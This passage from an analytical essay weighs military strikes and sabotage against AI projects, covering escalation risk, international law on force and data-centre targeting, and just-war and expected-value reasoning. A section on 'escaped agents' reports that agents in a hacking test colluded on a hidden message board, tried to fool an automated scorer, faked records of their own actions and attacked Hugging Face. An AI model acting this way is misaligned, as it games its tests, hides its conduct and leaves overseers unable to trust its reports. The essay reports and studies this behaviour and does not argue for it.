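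Much of his analysis is also a reason not to strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If doing so takes years, a government that comes second has time for less dangerous responses. The proposal to steal Chinese AGI also makes sense only if the fear is domination by China, because anyone who thought the AI was out of control would not want a second copy.

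RAND already runs exercises of roughly the kind Stokes has in mind. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an acute security crisis that also signals where AI is heading, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means. A wargame described in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* came close to a showdown between nuclear powers, although no one bombed a data centre. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip plants are. The moderator's ruling is weak evidence about what China would do, but the game is a reminder that measures milder than a strike can also escalate.

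### How a strike could escalate

A government that loses a data centre will probably want to retaliate. If it responds with one strike on one building, the exchange might end there. But the response might be larger than the original attack, as Karl Mueller explains in Kreps and colleagues. A country that is losing the race could be quite willing to trade data centres with the leader, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. To deter such a country, the leader has to threaten more than an equal loss. If deterrence fails, the leader must either carry out that larger threat or admit that it was bluffing.

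The victim might also attack the attacker's data centres to keep it from pulling ahead. Once the victim's project is destroyed, the attacker's may be the most advanced one left, and the victim could use the attacker's argument for the first strike to justify striking back. An attacker that had already shut down its own training would remove this motive, which is a practical reason, apart from fairness, for Yudkowsky's condition that nobody use the ban to gain an advantage. Retaliation could also involve other countries, since American companies keep data centres abroad and Iran has already attacked some of them in the Gulf.

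Worse, the victim might begin to fear for its nuclear deterrent. Miles Brundage warns in the same RAND volume that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to making its nuclear weapons useless. Bombing that state's AI project could strengthen the belief, because the attacker would seem to be keeping the state defenceless while improving its own AI. James Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes AI has improved the odds of success, because few political gains would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. A strike on a leading AI project could easily create such a crisis.

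Covert sabotage is meant to avoid all this, and Stokes is probably right that most cyberattacks would not bring massive retaliation. But a victim may discover an intrusion before learning its purpose. Hackers who have entered a power grid to cut off a data centre could also black out an air base, and during a standoff over Taiwan the victim might reasonably conclude that war had begun. Mueller is confident that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but he doubts that anyone, including the victim, knows in advance where the limit is.

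Fearon sees one reassuring effect of hacking. A military that suspects intruders in its systems may be less inclined to start a complicated operation, because it can't be sure the operation will work. This seems right when a government has time to think, but a government that expects its weapons to stop working very soon may use them while it still can.

Finally, the intelligence might be wrong. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Seizing one ship would not necessarily have led to war, so Biddle's title may exaggerate. Still,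 the military prepared to act on a mistake about a physical cargo, which is much easier to check than how close a laboratory is to AGI.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that estimates of the American lead in frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. An official still relying on the older figure would be badly wrong about how much time was left.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. In an invented example, analysts watch 200 large projects, of which 10 are close to a dangerous system. They correctly identify 9 of the 10, but they also wrongly flag one in ten of the rest, which is 19 harmless projects. Of their 28 alarms, 9 are right, so a government that attacked on every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three. A careful government would look for more evidence before attacking,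 but in a crisis it might not think it had time.

### Three kinds of target

The danger of war depends heavily on the target. The table gives rough judgements for three targets: a weak state without nuclear weapons, North Korea, and a great power. In the first two rows, the attacker is a coalition that includes the United States and China. In the third row, one of those countries attacks the other.

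| Target | Would a strike stop the project? | Likely response | What else might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state without nuclear weapons | Probably, if it has one large site and cannot buy more chips | Missiles, drones or attacks on shipping | Chip embargo, sanctions, an offer to join the treaty |
| North Korea | Perhaps, if the coalition can find the site | Attacks on South Korea, and nuclear use if the regime expects to fall | Chip embargo, Chinese pressure |
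| China or the United States | Only briefly, because the work could move to other sites | Attacks on bases, data centres and power plants, with a serious risk of nuclear war | A mutual halt, trade pressure |

The case for force looks best against a weak state, which cannot threaten the attacker's survival and would struggle to replace its chips. But a country without nuclear weapons can still do a great deal of damage. Iran, which is stronger than most such countries, has disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz for months. A weak state may also have a powerful ally that the attacker would have to deal with. And a new project in a poor country is the easiest to stop without force, by refusing to sell it chips.

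North Korea, which Yudkowsky has used as a hypothetical case, is poor too, but it has nuclear weapons. Even in 1994, before it had tested one, fear of a wider war helped dissuade the United States from attacking its reactor. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a country whose AGI had given it an amazing arms industry would not be much better able to conquer North Korea, or even coerce it.

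Kim Jong Un would have strong reasons not to use nuclear weapons over one lost building, since the American response would end his rule. But the first bombs of a limited strike would look the same from Pyongyang as the first bombs of a war to remove him. MIRI's draft treaty forbids regime change and requires the attacker to state its aims publicly, which might help if Kim believed the statement. He has less reason to believe such a statement now that the United States and Israel have killed Iran's Supreme Leader.

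If China belonged to the coalition, it could probably keep North Korea from getting enough chips for a large training run. The coalition might therefore seldom need to bomb North Korea, the example meant to show why it must be ready to bomb a nuclear power.

A limited strike on a great power would anger it but do little to stop its AI development. Mueller notes that crippling the American AI industry by armed attack would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks", and that much the same is true of China's. An attack large enough to work would look like a major war and might well become one.

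The attacker would then have to strike again whenever the victim rebuilt, and each round would add to the risk. If each round had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance over ten rounds would be about 40%. At 1% per round, it would be nearly 10%. These figures are invented too, and the true risk would probably change from one round to the next, but a campaign of repeated strikes is much more dangerous than the single airstrike people tend to imagine.

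The stronger the target, the less likely a strike is to succeed and the more likely it is to start a catastrophic war. This is a problem for supporters of force because the strongest countries also have the most dangerous projects. Their best answer is that the threat is meant to make a strike unnecessary, and that a great power would have to take even a small chance of such a war seriously. But the country making the threat faces the same risk, so its rival may not believe it. Anyone who would carry out the threat anyway must make the moral and strategic judgment that extinction is likely enough to justify a nuclear war.

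### When would a state be tempted?

Burdette and Demelash thought a preventive war over AGI improbable, and Mueller gives some reasons why they could be right. For the AI race to cause a war, AI has to make leaders more interested in attacking, and deterrence has to fail. Most writing on the subject concentrates on the motive, but many governments have had a motive for war and stayed at peace because the likely losses looked too great. Mueller sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world far more dangerous.

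China may not even have a motive to sabotage American AI projects. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learn and put the technology to use faster than the United States does. In that case it would gain more from spying on American laboratories than from wrecking them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

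American leaders also have some reason to be patient. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of dominance in AI does not threaten American survival, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but not to the fear that China will lose control of its AI.

A leader who expected to lose everything by waiting would be the most tempted to strike. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel much the same. Public talk can feed that expectation. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that the MAIM paper presents the outcome it advocates as inevitable, in what looks like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. If strategists keep telling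 governments that rivals will attack any bid for superintelligence, some governments may decide to attack first.

### Racing also risks war

The race to build AGI could itself lead to war, so it would be unfair to compare the risks of a strike with those of a peaceful future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war as one of five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They observe that people usually want to win the race because they think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. A rival that believes this has a reason to go to war before it loses, especially if the country in the lead can't convincingly promise not to abuse its power. A government that argues persuasively that it must win therefore gives its rivals more reason to fear it.

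Supporters of racing often think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view, which they reject, by giving a country 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They mean only the order to matter. But if one treats the points as real amounts, they show how quickly a risk of war changes the answer. Suppose that a war is worth −20, and that racing causes one with probability *q*, while holding back never does. Racing alone is then worth:

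4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 4 − 24*q*

This is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint once *q* is above about 4%. If the rival is already racing, joining in is worth 2 − 22*q*, which beats holding back until *q* reaches about 9%. Between those two figures, each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise race. The problem is then a lack of trust, which inspections could help with in a way they could not in a true prisoner's dilemma.

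Better security might not make a race safer. If a laboratory keeps out hackers and spies, a frightened rival can no longer quietly slow the project or reassure itself by stealing a copy, and armed strikes may be the only threat it has left. Hendrycks and Khoja had a similar worry about Russia. Frelinger and Mueller favour making the whole AI industry resilient, so that bombing it would fail too. That could work, but Mueller admits that a defence with gaps may do little good, because the attacker can choose the weakest point. Closing the digital gaps will also probably take less time than moving or burying the buildings, which could leave some dangerous years when hacking would fail but bombing would still work.

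Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks that a faster race might be safer if it is also more open. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and speed would shorten it. Brundage objects that companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps has a point about uncertainty, but her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and countries that fear sabotage have good reason to be secretive.

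An unrestrained AI race could itself lead to war, so refusing to strike doesn't guarantee peace. That weakens one objection to force, but it is a better argument for a mutual halt, which would reduce the risk of war from racing without adding the risk of war from bombing. A strike becomes relevant only after a halt has failed, and by then the country that refused to stop is likely to be either small enough for others to cut off its chip supply or strong enough to fight back.

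## Would international law allow it?

A government that closes a data centre on its own territory answers to its own courts. International law matters when one state attacks a project in another. Such an attack must satisfy both the rules on when a state may use force and the rules on what it may attack once fighting has begun.

### The ban on force

After the Second World War, the UN Charter took the right to resort to force away from individual states and gave it to the Security Council (The National, 2026). Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another country. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII, or a state defends itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

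The UN Charter also bans threats of force, which people often overlook. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. So if bombing a data centre would break the Charter, threatening to bomb anyone who crosses a declared redline would break it too. The armed strikes in MAIM and the warnings in Yudkowsky and Soares's book both depend on such threats. However, states make such threats fairly often and seldom face consequences.

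### The Caroline test

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally. Others accept that a state may act when an attack is imminent, and they usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

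After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration tried to loosen this test. Its 2002 security strategy argued that terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without any visible preparation, so the United States might have to act while the time and place of an attack were still uncertain. Few governments accepted this. Britain's attorney general advised in March 2003 that international law recognised no right to use force pre-emptively except against an imminent attack. Even the formal American and British case for invading Iraq relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Council, and warned that allowing one country to act alone would mean allowing every country to do so.

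The attempt had some effect. The United States, Britain and Australia now hold that whether an attack is imminent depends on how soon it may come, how likely and how large it is, and whether the threatened state will get another chance to prevent it. But they developed this view mainly for terrorist groups that were already attacking them.

### Is an unfinished AI an armed attack?

The best legal argument for striking an AI project early is that it may be the last chance to act, since a fast intelligence recursion might leave no time later. But the argument applies only if the strike would prevent an armed attack. Suppose a government announced that it would use its AI to disable its neighbours' nuclear forces, and was a few weeks from completing the system. The neighbours would have a serious claim under Article 51, at least on the looser view of imminence. Losing control of an AI, however,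 would be an accident, and an accident isn't an armed attack, no matter how many people it might kill, just as a leak from a foreign virus laboratory wouldn't be one. The case for self-defence would be stronger if an AI had already escaped and was attacking other countries' systems, although destroying the data centre that trained it might then achieve little.

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about strategic competition and did not weigh the risk of extinction. A supporter of force could fairly reply that the drafters of Article 51 hadn't either, and that in the same 1996 opinion the ICJ did not rule out even the use of nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. But the judges were discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and did not suggest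 that a threat to its survival gives a state the right to defend itself before anyone attacks.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues claims that Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" may justify pre-emptive action against superintelligence. The precedents in their commentary are weaker than this suggests:

- The UN sanctions on Iran came from the Security Council, so they show what the Council may do.
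- Nobody has admitted making Stuxnet, so no government has defended it as lawful.
- For the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, the United States and Britain cited earlier Council resolutions. Russia and China rejected that reading.
- For the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the attackers did claim self-defence, and other governments disputed it.

Only the strikes on Iran involved an open claim of self-defence against a weapon that did not yet exist. A drafter who wanted a firmer legal basis could drop the appeal to Article 51 and rely on the Security Council.

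### How states judged Osirak and Iran

Governments gave their clearest verdict on this kind of strike on 19 June 1981, twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* quoted Article 2(4) and condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for it. The resolution recognised Iraq's right to compensation but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

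The Security Council's vote is strong evidence against a right to destroy unfinished weapons projects. It doesn't settle every case, because the members had different reasons for their votes. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which implies that a state that had done so might have had a better argument. Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had done neither.

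When Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, hardly any government protested. Their silence is weak evidence of what the law allows, because Israel did not admit the raid and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor.

Governments split over the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Russia and China condemned them, while G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers were unconvinced, because Iran had not built a bomb, let alone decided to use one. Defenders of the strikes could answer that Israel and Iran had already exchanged fire in 2024, but that argument would not be available to a government that bombed an AI company in a country at peace.

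The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that neither Security Council authority nor self-defence covers the American attack in the war of 2026. It adds that the illegality "is not in dispute", which is too strong given how governments had divided a year earlier. Still, more governments will tolerate a strike on an unpopular country than will endorse a general right to carry one out, because most can imagine being the target.

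### Countries that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. MIRI explains that Article I of its draft treaty does not oblige members to enforce the ban on non-members, but does require them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Article XII also lets members use force against non-members. Members can promise not to punish one another for such an attack, but they can't waive another country's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. If the draft treaty conflicts with the Charter, Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority.

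Members could put much milder pressure on non-members by denying them chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and "Non-Parties are denied such access". Members may generally refuse to sell chips to whomever they like, subject to their trade agreements, but that freedom doesn't cover destroying chips a non-member already owns.

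Force against a member that cheats has a better legal basis, because the member arguably consented when it signed. The founding treaty of the African Union, for instance, allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must first decide to intervene, whereas MIRI's draft lets any member attack on its own judgement. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts once the government under attack objects.

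If almost every country joined the treaty and treated its ban as law, the ban might in time become customary law, which binds even states that never signed, except those that objected from the start. An AI project in a state bound this way would be unlawful, but that alone would not permit anyone to bomb it.

The UN Security Council could declare a superintelligence project a threat to the peace and authorise its destruction. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council act against any "threat to the peace", so it need not wait for an imminent attack, and its decisions bind every UN member. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups.

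Such a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. If Washington and Beijing agreed, they would need seven more votes, and Russia, France and Britain would each have to vote in favor or abstain. Passing one seems achievable against a weak state that defied a nearly universal ban. It is hopeless against any of the five permanent members, including the two with the most advanced AI projects and the one that Yudkowsky used as his example of a holdout.

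### Sabotage and countermeasures

Covert sabotage is more likely to be lawful. Lawyers usually judge whether a cyberattack counts as force by comparing its effects with those of a bomb. A hack that burned down a power station would probably count. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data, so that its AI learns the wrong things, probably falls short of force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has formally called it one.

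Sabotage below that level may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that the intended result matters more than the act of corrupting the data. If the United States wanted to dictate China's choices, the operation could be coercion.

Sabotage that quietly spoils a training run may be lawful, but it is harder to defend when its purpose is to force a rival to abandon a policy, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks under MAIM to do. Some governments, including France, also hold that a cyberattack with effects on their territory violates their sovereignty even if it coerces nobody, though Britain recognises no such rule.

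A state may sometimes take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press another state to stop its own unlawful conduct. They must be proportionate, and reversible where possible, and they can't involve force. If a treaty member secretly exceeded the training limit, the other members would have grounds to freeze its assets or perhaps to disrupt the training run. They would have no such grounds against a country outside the treaty unless it had broken some other rule, and Corn and Jensen think that AI research in most cases doesn't break any.

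*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. It derives this duty from the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before guarding against irreversible harm.

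If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that let a company pursue superintelligence without controls would be breaking international law even if it had signed no treaty, and other states might be entitled to take countermeasures. But they acknowledge that the exact legal form of the precautionary principle is disputed. A duty to regulate is also much vaguer than a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and a government could claim to meet that duty by setting up a licensing office and requiring some safety tests.

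Harold Koh, who was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, and Walton also want the law to move faster. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), they argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international efforts to regulate AI urgent. As Just Security notes, most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, so states do not have to start from nothing. The ICJ has applied the ban on force to weapons of every kind, and the ban protects a country even if its AI developers are careless.

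### The plea of necessity

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After attempts to refloat it failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later used the case to illustrate necessity, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency.

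The International Law Commission's 2001 rules allow a state to plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that helped to cause the emergency cannot use the plea.

Necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defence does, because it requires no attacker. It can also cover more distant dangers. In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant danger might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky would say that this describes superintelligence. But Hungary lost on this point because the court found the environmental damage it feared too uncertain, and experts disagree far more about AI than engineers usually do about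 dams. The last condition, that the state must not have contributed to the danger, would also be a problem for the United States or China, whose own companies did much to start the race.

Necessity could not excuse an airstrike in any case, because it cannot excuse breaking the most fundamental rules of international law. The standard example of such a rule is the ban on aggression. A few lawyers argue that very small uses of force escape this limit, but destroying a $30 billion data centre would not qualify. At most, necessity might excuse a state that broke a trade agreement to cut off chip supplies, or carried out some kinds of hacking. The state might still owe compensation, as Bostrom suggested in his scheme.

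### Data centres as targets

The law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Even a state with the right to use force may attack only military objectives, and all other objects are civilian. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a "definite military advantage".

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centres. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI for military operations would qualify. The armed forces must be using that particular building or be almost certain to use it, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. Past training of a model that an army later adopted isn't enough either.

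A data center where a company trains a superintelligence for commercial purposes would therefore be a civilian object, even during a war. A project feared as a means of domination can sometimes meet the test for a military objective, since a government may plan to give the finished AI to its armed forces. The danger that developers will lose control of an AI doesn't make their project a military objective, because an accident wouldn't contribute to anyone's military action, so the project that most worries MIRI might be among those the law protects best.

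An attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television claimed that the attacks on Amazon's data centres were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) points out that an attacker may not strike first and find out afterwards. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because there is no public evidence of whether any army was using the buildings, but it agrees that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using them or almost certain to do so.

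Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, military use can make the whole building a target. Even then, the rule of proportionality requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. States disagree about which harm to include. The United States and Israel leave out harm to civilian parts of the target itself, and Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* finds that the military manuals of Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark also treat a mixed object as a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count harm to the civilian parts.

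Suppose that one building runs an army's targeting software, several hospitals' records and a national payment system. If the attacker could foresee the following effects, the two views would treat them like this:

| Effect of the strike | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Patients die because hospitals lose their records | Counts | Counts |
| Fire destroys servers used only by civilians | Does not count | Counts |
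| People cannot use their bank accounts for two days | Does not count | Does not count |
| Payments stay down and people go severely hungry | Counts | Counts |

Harm to civilians is hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services a data centre supports. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that attacking a data centre can offer a definite military advantage even if its data is backed up elsewhere. Just Security agrees, but adds that backups reduce the advantage, so it justifies less civilian harm. An attacker could therefore justify very little civilian harm to destroy one copy of an AI model whose weights are stored in several places.

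The proportionality rule lets attackers weigh civilian harm only against military advantage, so they could not count the full value of preventing extinction, which would outweigh almost any number of deaths. Under MIRI's draft, attackers should limit civilian harm where the mission allows. The existing rule is stricter because it forbids an attack that would cause excessive harm even if the mission cannot succeed any other way.

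The defending state must also take feasible steps to protect its civilians, such as keeping military systems out of buildings that hold medical or banking data. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence documents, and Amazon makes self-contained modules for the Pentagon. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A government that puts a military AI project in the same building as hospital records fails in its duty to its own civilians, but an attacker must still take the expected harm to patients into account.

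## Can force be morally justified when the feared harm is extinction?

International law would forbid most strikes on an AI project, but someone who expects the project to kill everyone may think breaking the law is a small price to pay. According to *You can't trust violence*, an essay that opposes private attacks on AI companies, it is "hard to think of a more legitimate use of violence" than a government preventing the deaths of everyone alive. Few people would disagree, provided the attack really did prevent those deaths. The full argument has five premises:

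1. The project carries a serious risk of killing everyone.
2. Force would reduce that risk.
3. Nothing milder would reduce it enough.
4. The harm that force does is proportionate to the harm it prevents.
5. The attacker has the right to act.

These premises roughly match the tests of just war theory, a long tradition about when and how states may fight. The philosopher John Lango applies four of them to preventive action against weapons of mass destruction: just cause, last resort, proportionality and legitimate authority. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) discusses another, a reasonable prospect of success. A supporter of force needs all five premises to be true. Someone who was 80% sure of each, and whose doubts were unrelated, would be only about 33% sure of the whole argument.

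### How likely is extinction?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey adds that other wordings of the question got similar answers, including one with a median of 10%. These figures also cover loss of power without extinction, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower.

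Estimates of the risk depend on whom one asks, and how. Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it started. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked them an open question about what worried them most. Most didn't mention an existential threat, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But a researcher could think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about something else.

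Careful discussion doesn't seem to settle how large the risk from AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

In May and June 2026, the same institute asked a larger panel about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly.

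Some of the people building AI give higher figures. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as seeing a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News reported the figure in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates as high as 99.9%, but warns that they are hard to compare because people mean different things by "doom" and often give no time frame.

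Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls an estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has any data on such extinctions. That description is fair, but nobody has data on full-scale nuclear wars either, and governments still have to judge how likely one is. The estimates show that many informed people think the risk is far from negligible, but they aren't reliable enough to choose between 1% and 20%, and the case for a strike depends heavily on that choice.

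These estimates also cover AI as a whole. If ten projects could each end in disaster, the risk from any one of them is smaller, and so is the benefit of destroying it.

### What the escaped agents add

Evidence about real systems should be better than surveys. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

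The agents mainly tried to learn how an automated scorer marked the test so that they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small-scale fakes.

The inquiry's findings are a strong reason to stop assuming that AI agents won't cooperate against their developers' wishes or hide what they have done. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. The inquiry was also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week in July, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the transcripts.

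Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows how hard the problem is to fix. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to establish whether particular training runs taught agents to misbehave, and whether the planned remedies would work. We can infer a good deal about superintelligence from the incident if ordinary training tends to produce such behaviour, but little if the cause was a few badly designed tests.

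One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is Cotra's opinion, not METR's finding, and the 50% is not an estimate of the probability of takeover.

### Would force help, and would anything milder?

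To avert extinction, a strike has to stop the targeted project and also keep anyone else from building the same thing. Destroying one site would probably delay a leading American or Chinese developer by only days or weeks, so the prospect of success looks poor unless the strike also frightens everyone into a lasting agreement. The prospect looks better against a newcomer that cannot replace its chips.

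In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2007) treats "last resort" as a test of whether force is necessary, and rejects the common reading that a government must try everything else first. If a government can avert a distant threat now but won't be able to later, acting early may be necessary even if there is still time to try other things. This helps the case for force, because an AI project may be hardest to stop when it is closest to success.

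Supporters of force have to show that milder measures would fail, and in 2026 governments had barely tried them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its own development after the Hugging Face attack, while the US Treasury's position was "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. A government that won't restrain its own companies can't claim that bombing another country's is its only remaining option. Restraint at home might also reduce the danger abroad, since Patell and Guest warn that other countries may develop AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States.

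At present, the claim that nothing milder than force would work is false for the great powers. It could become true of a small country that kept developing dangerous AI after most of the world had agreed to stop and had cut off its supply of chips.

### An expected-value sum

Proportionality is a comparison of the harm an attack prevents with the harm it does. When the harms are uncertain, one way to compare them is to multiply each by its probability.

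Suppose an AI project has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Suppose a strike has a 30% chance of preventing this, but a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 5 billion.

Expected lives saved: 8 billion × 10% × 30% = 240 million

Expected lives lost: 5 billion × 5% = 250 million

The calculation comes out against the strike, but so narrowly that a small correction reverses it. After the strike the risk of extinction is still 7%, so about 7% of the people the war kills would have died anyway. Leaving them out lowers the deaths counted against the strike to about 232 million. Larger changes to the numbers affect the result much more. This table changes one number at a time and leaves out the correction.

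| What changes | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Does the sum favour a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 million | 250 million | No, barely |
| Extinction risk is 1% | 24 million | 250 million | No |
| Extinction risk is 50% | 1.2 billion | 250 million | Yes |
| Strike has a 5% chance of averting it | 40 million | 250 million | No |
| Strike has a 60% chance of averting it | 480 million | 250 million | Yes |
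| War risk is 1% | 240 million | 50 million | Yes |
| War risk is 20% | 240 million | 1 billion | No |
| War kills 500 million | 240 million | 25 million | Yes |

A reasonable person might hold any of these values. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, the concerned group's 20% gives 480 million lives saved, while the sceptics' 0.12% gives about 3 million. The two groups would reach opposite verdicts on the same strike even if they agreed about the war.

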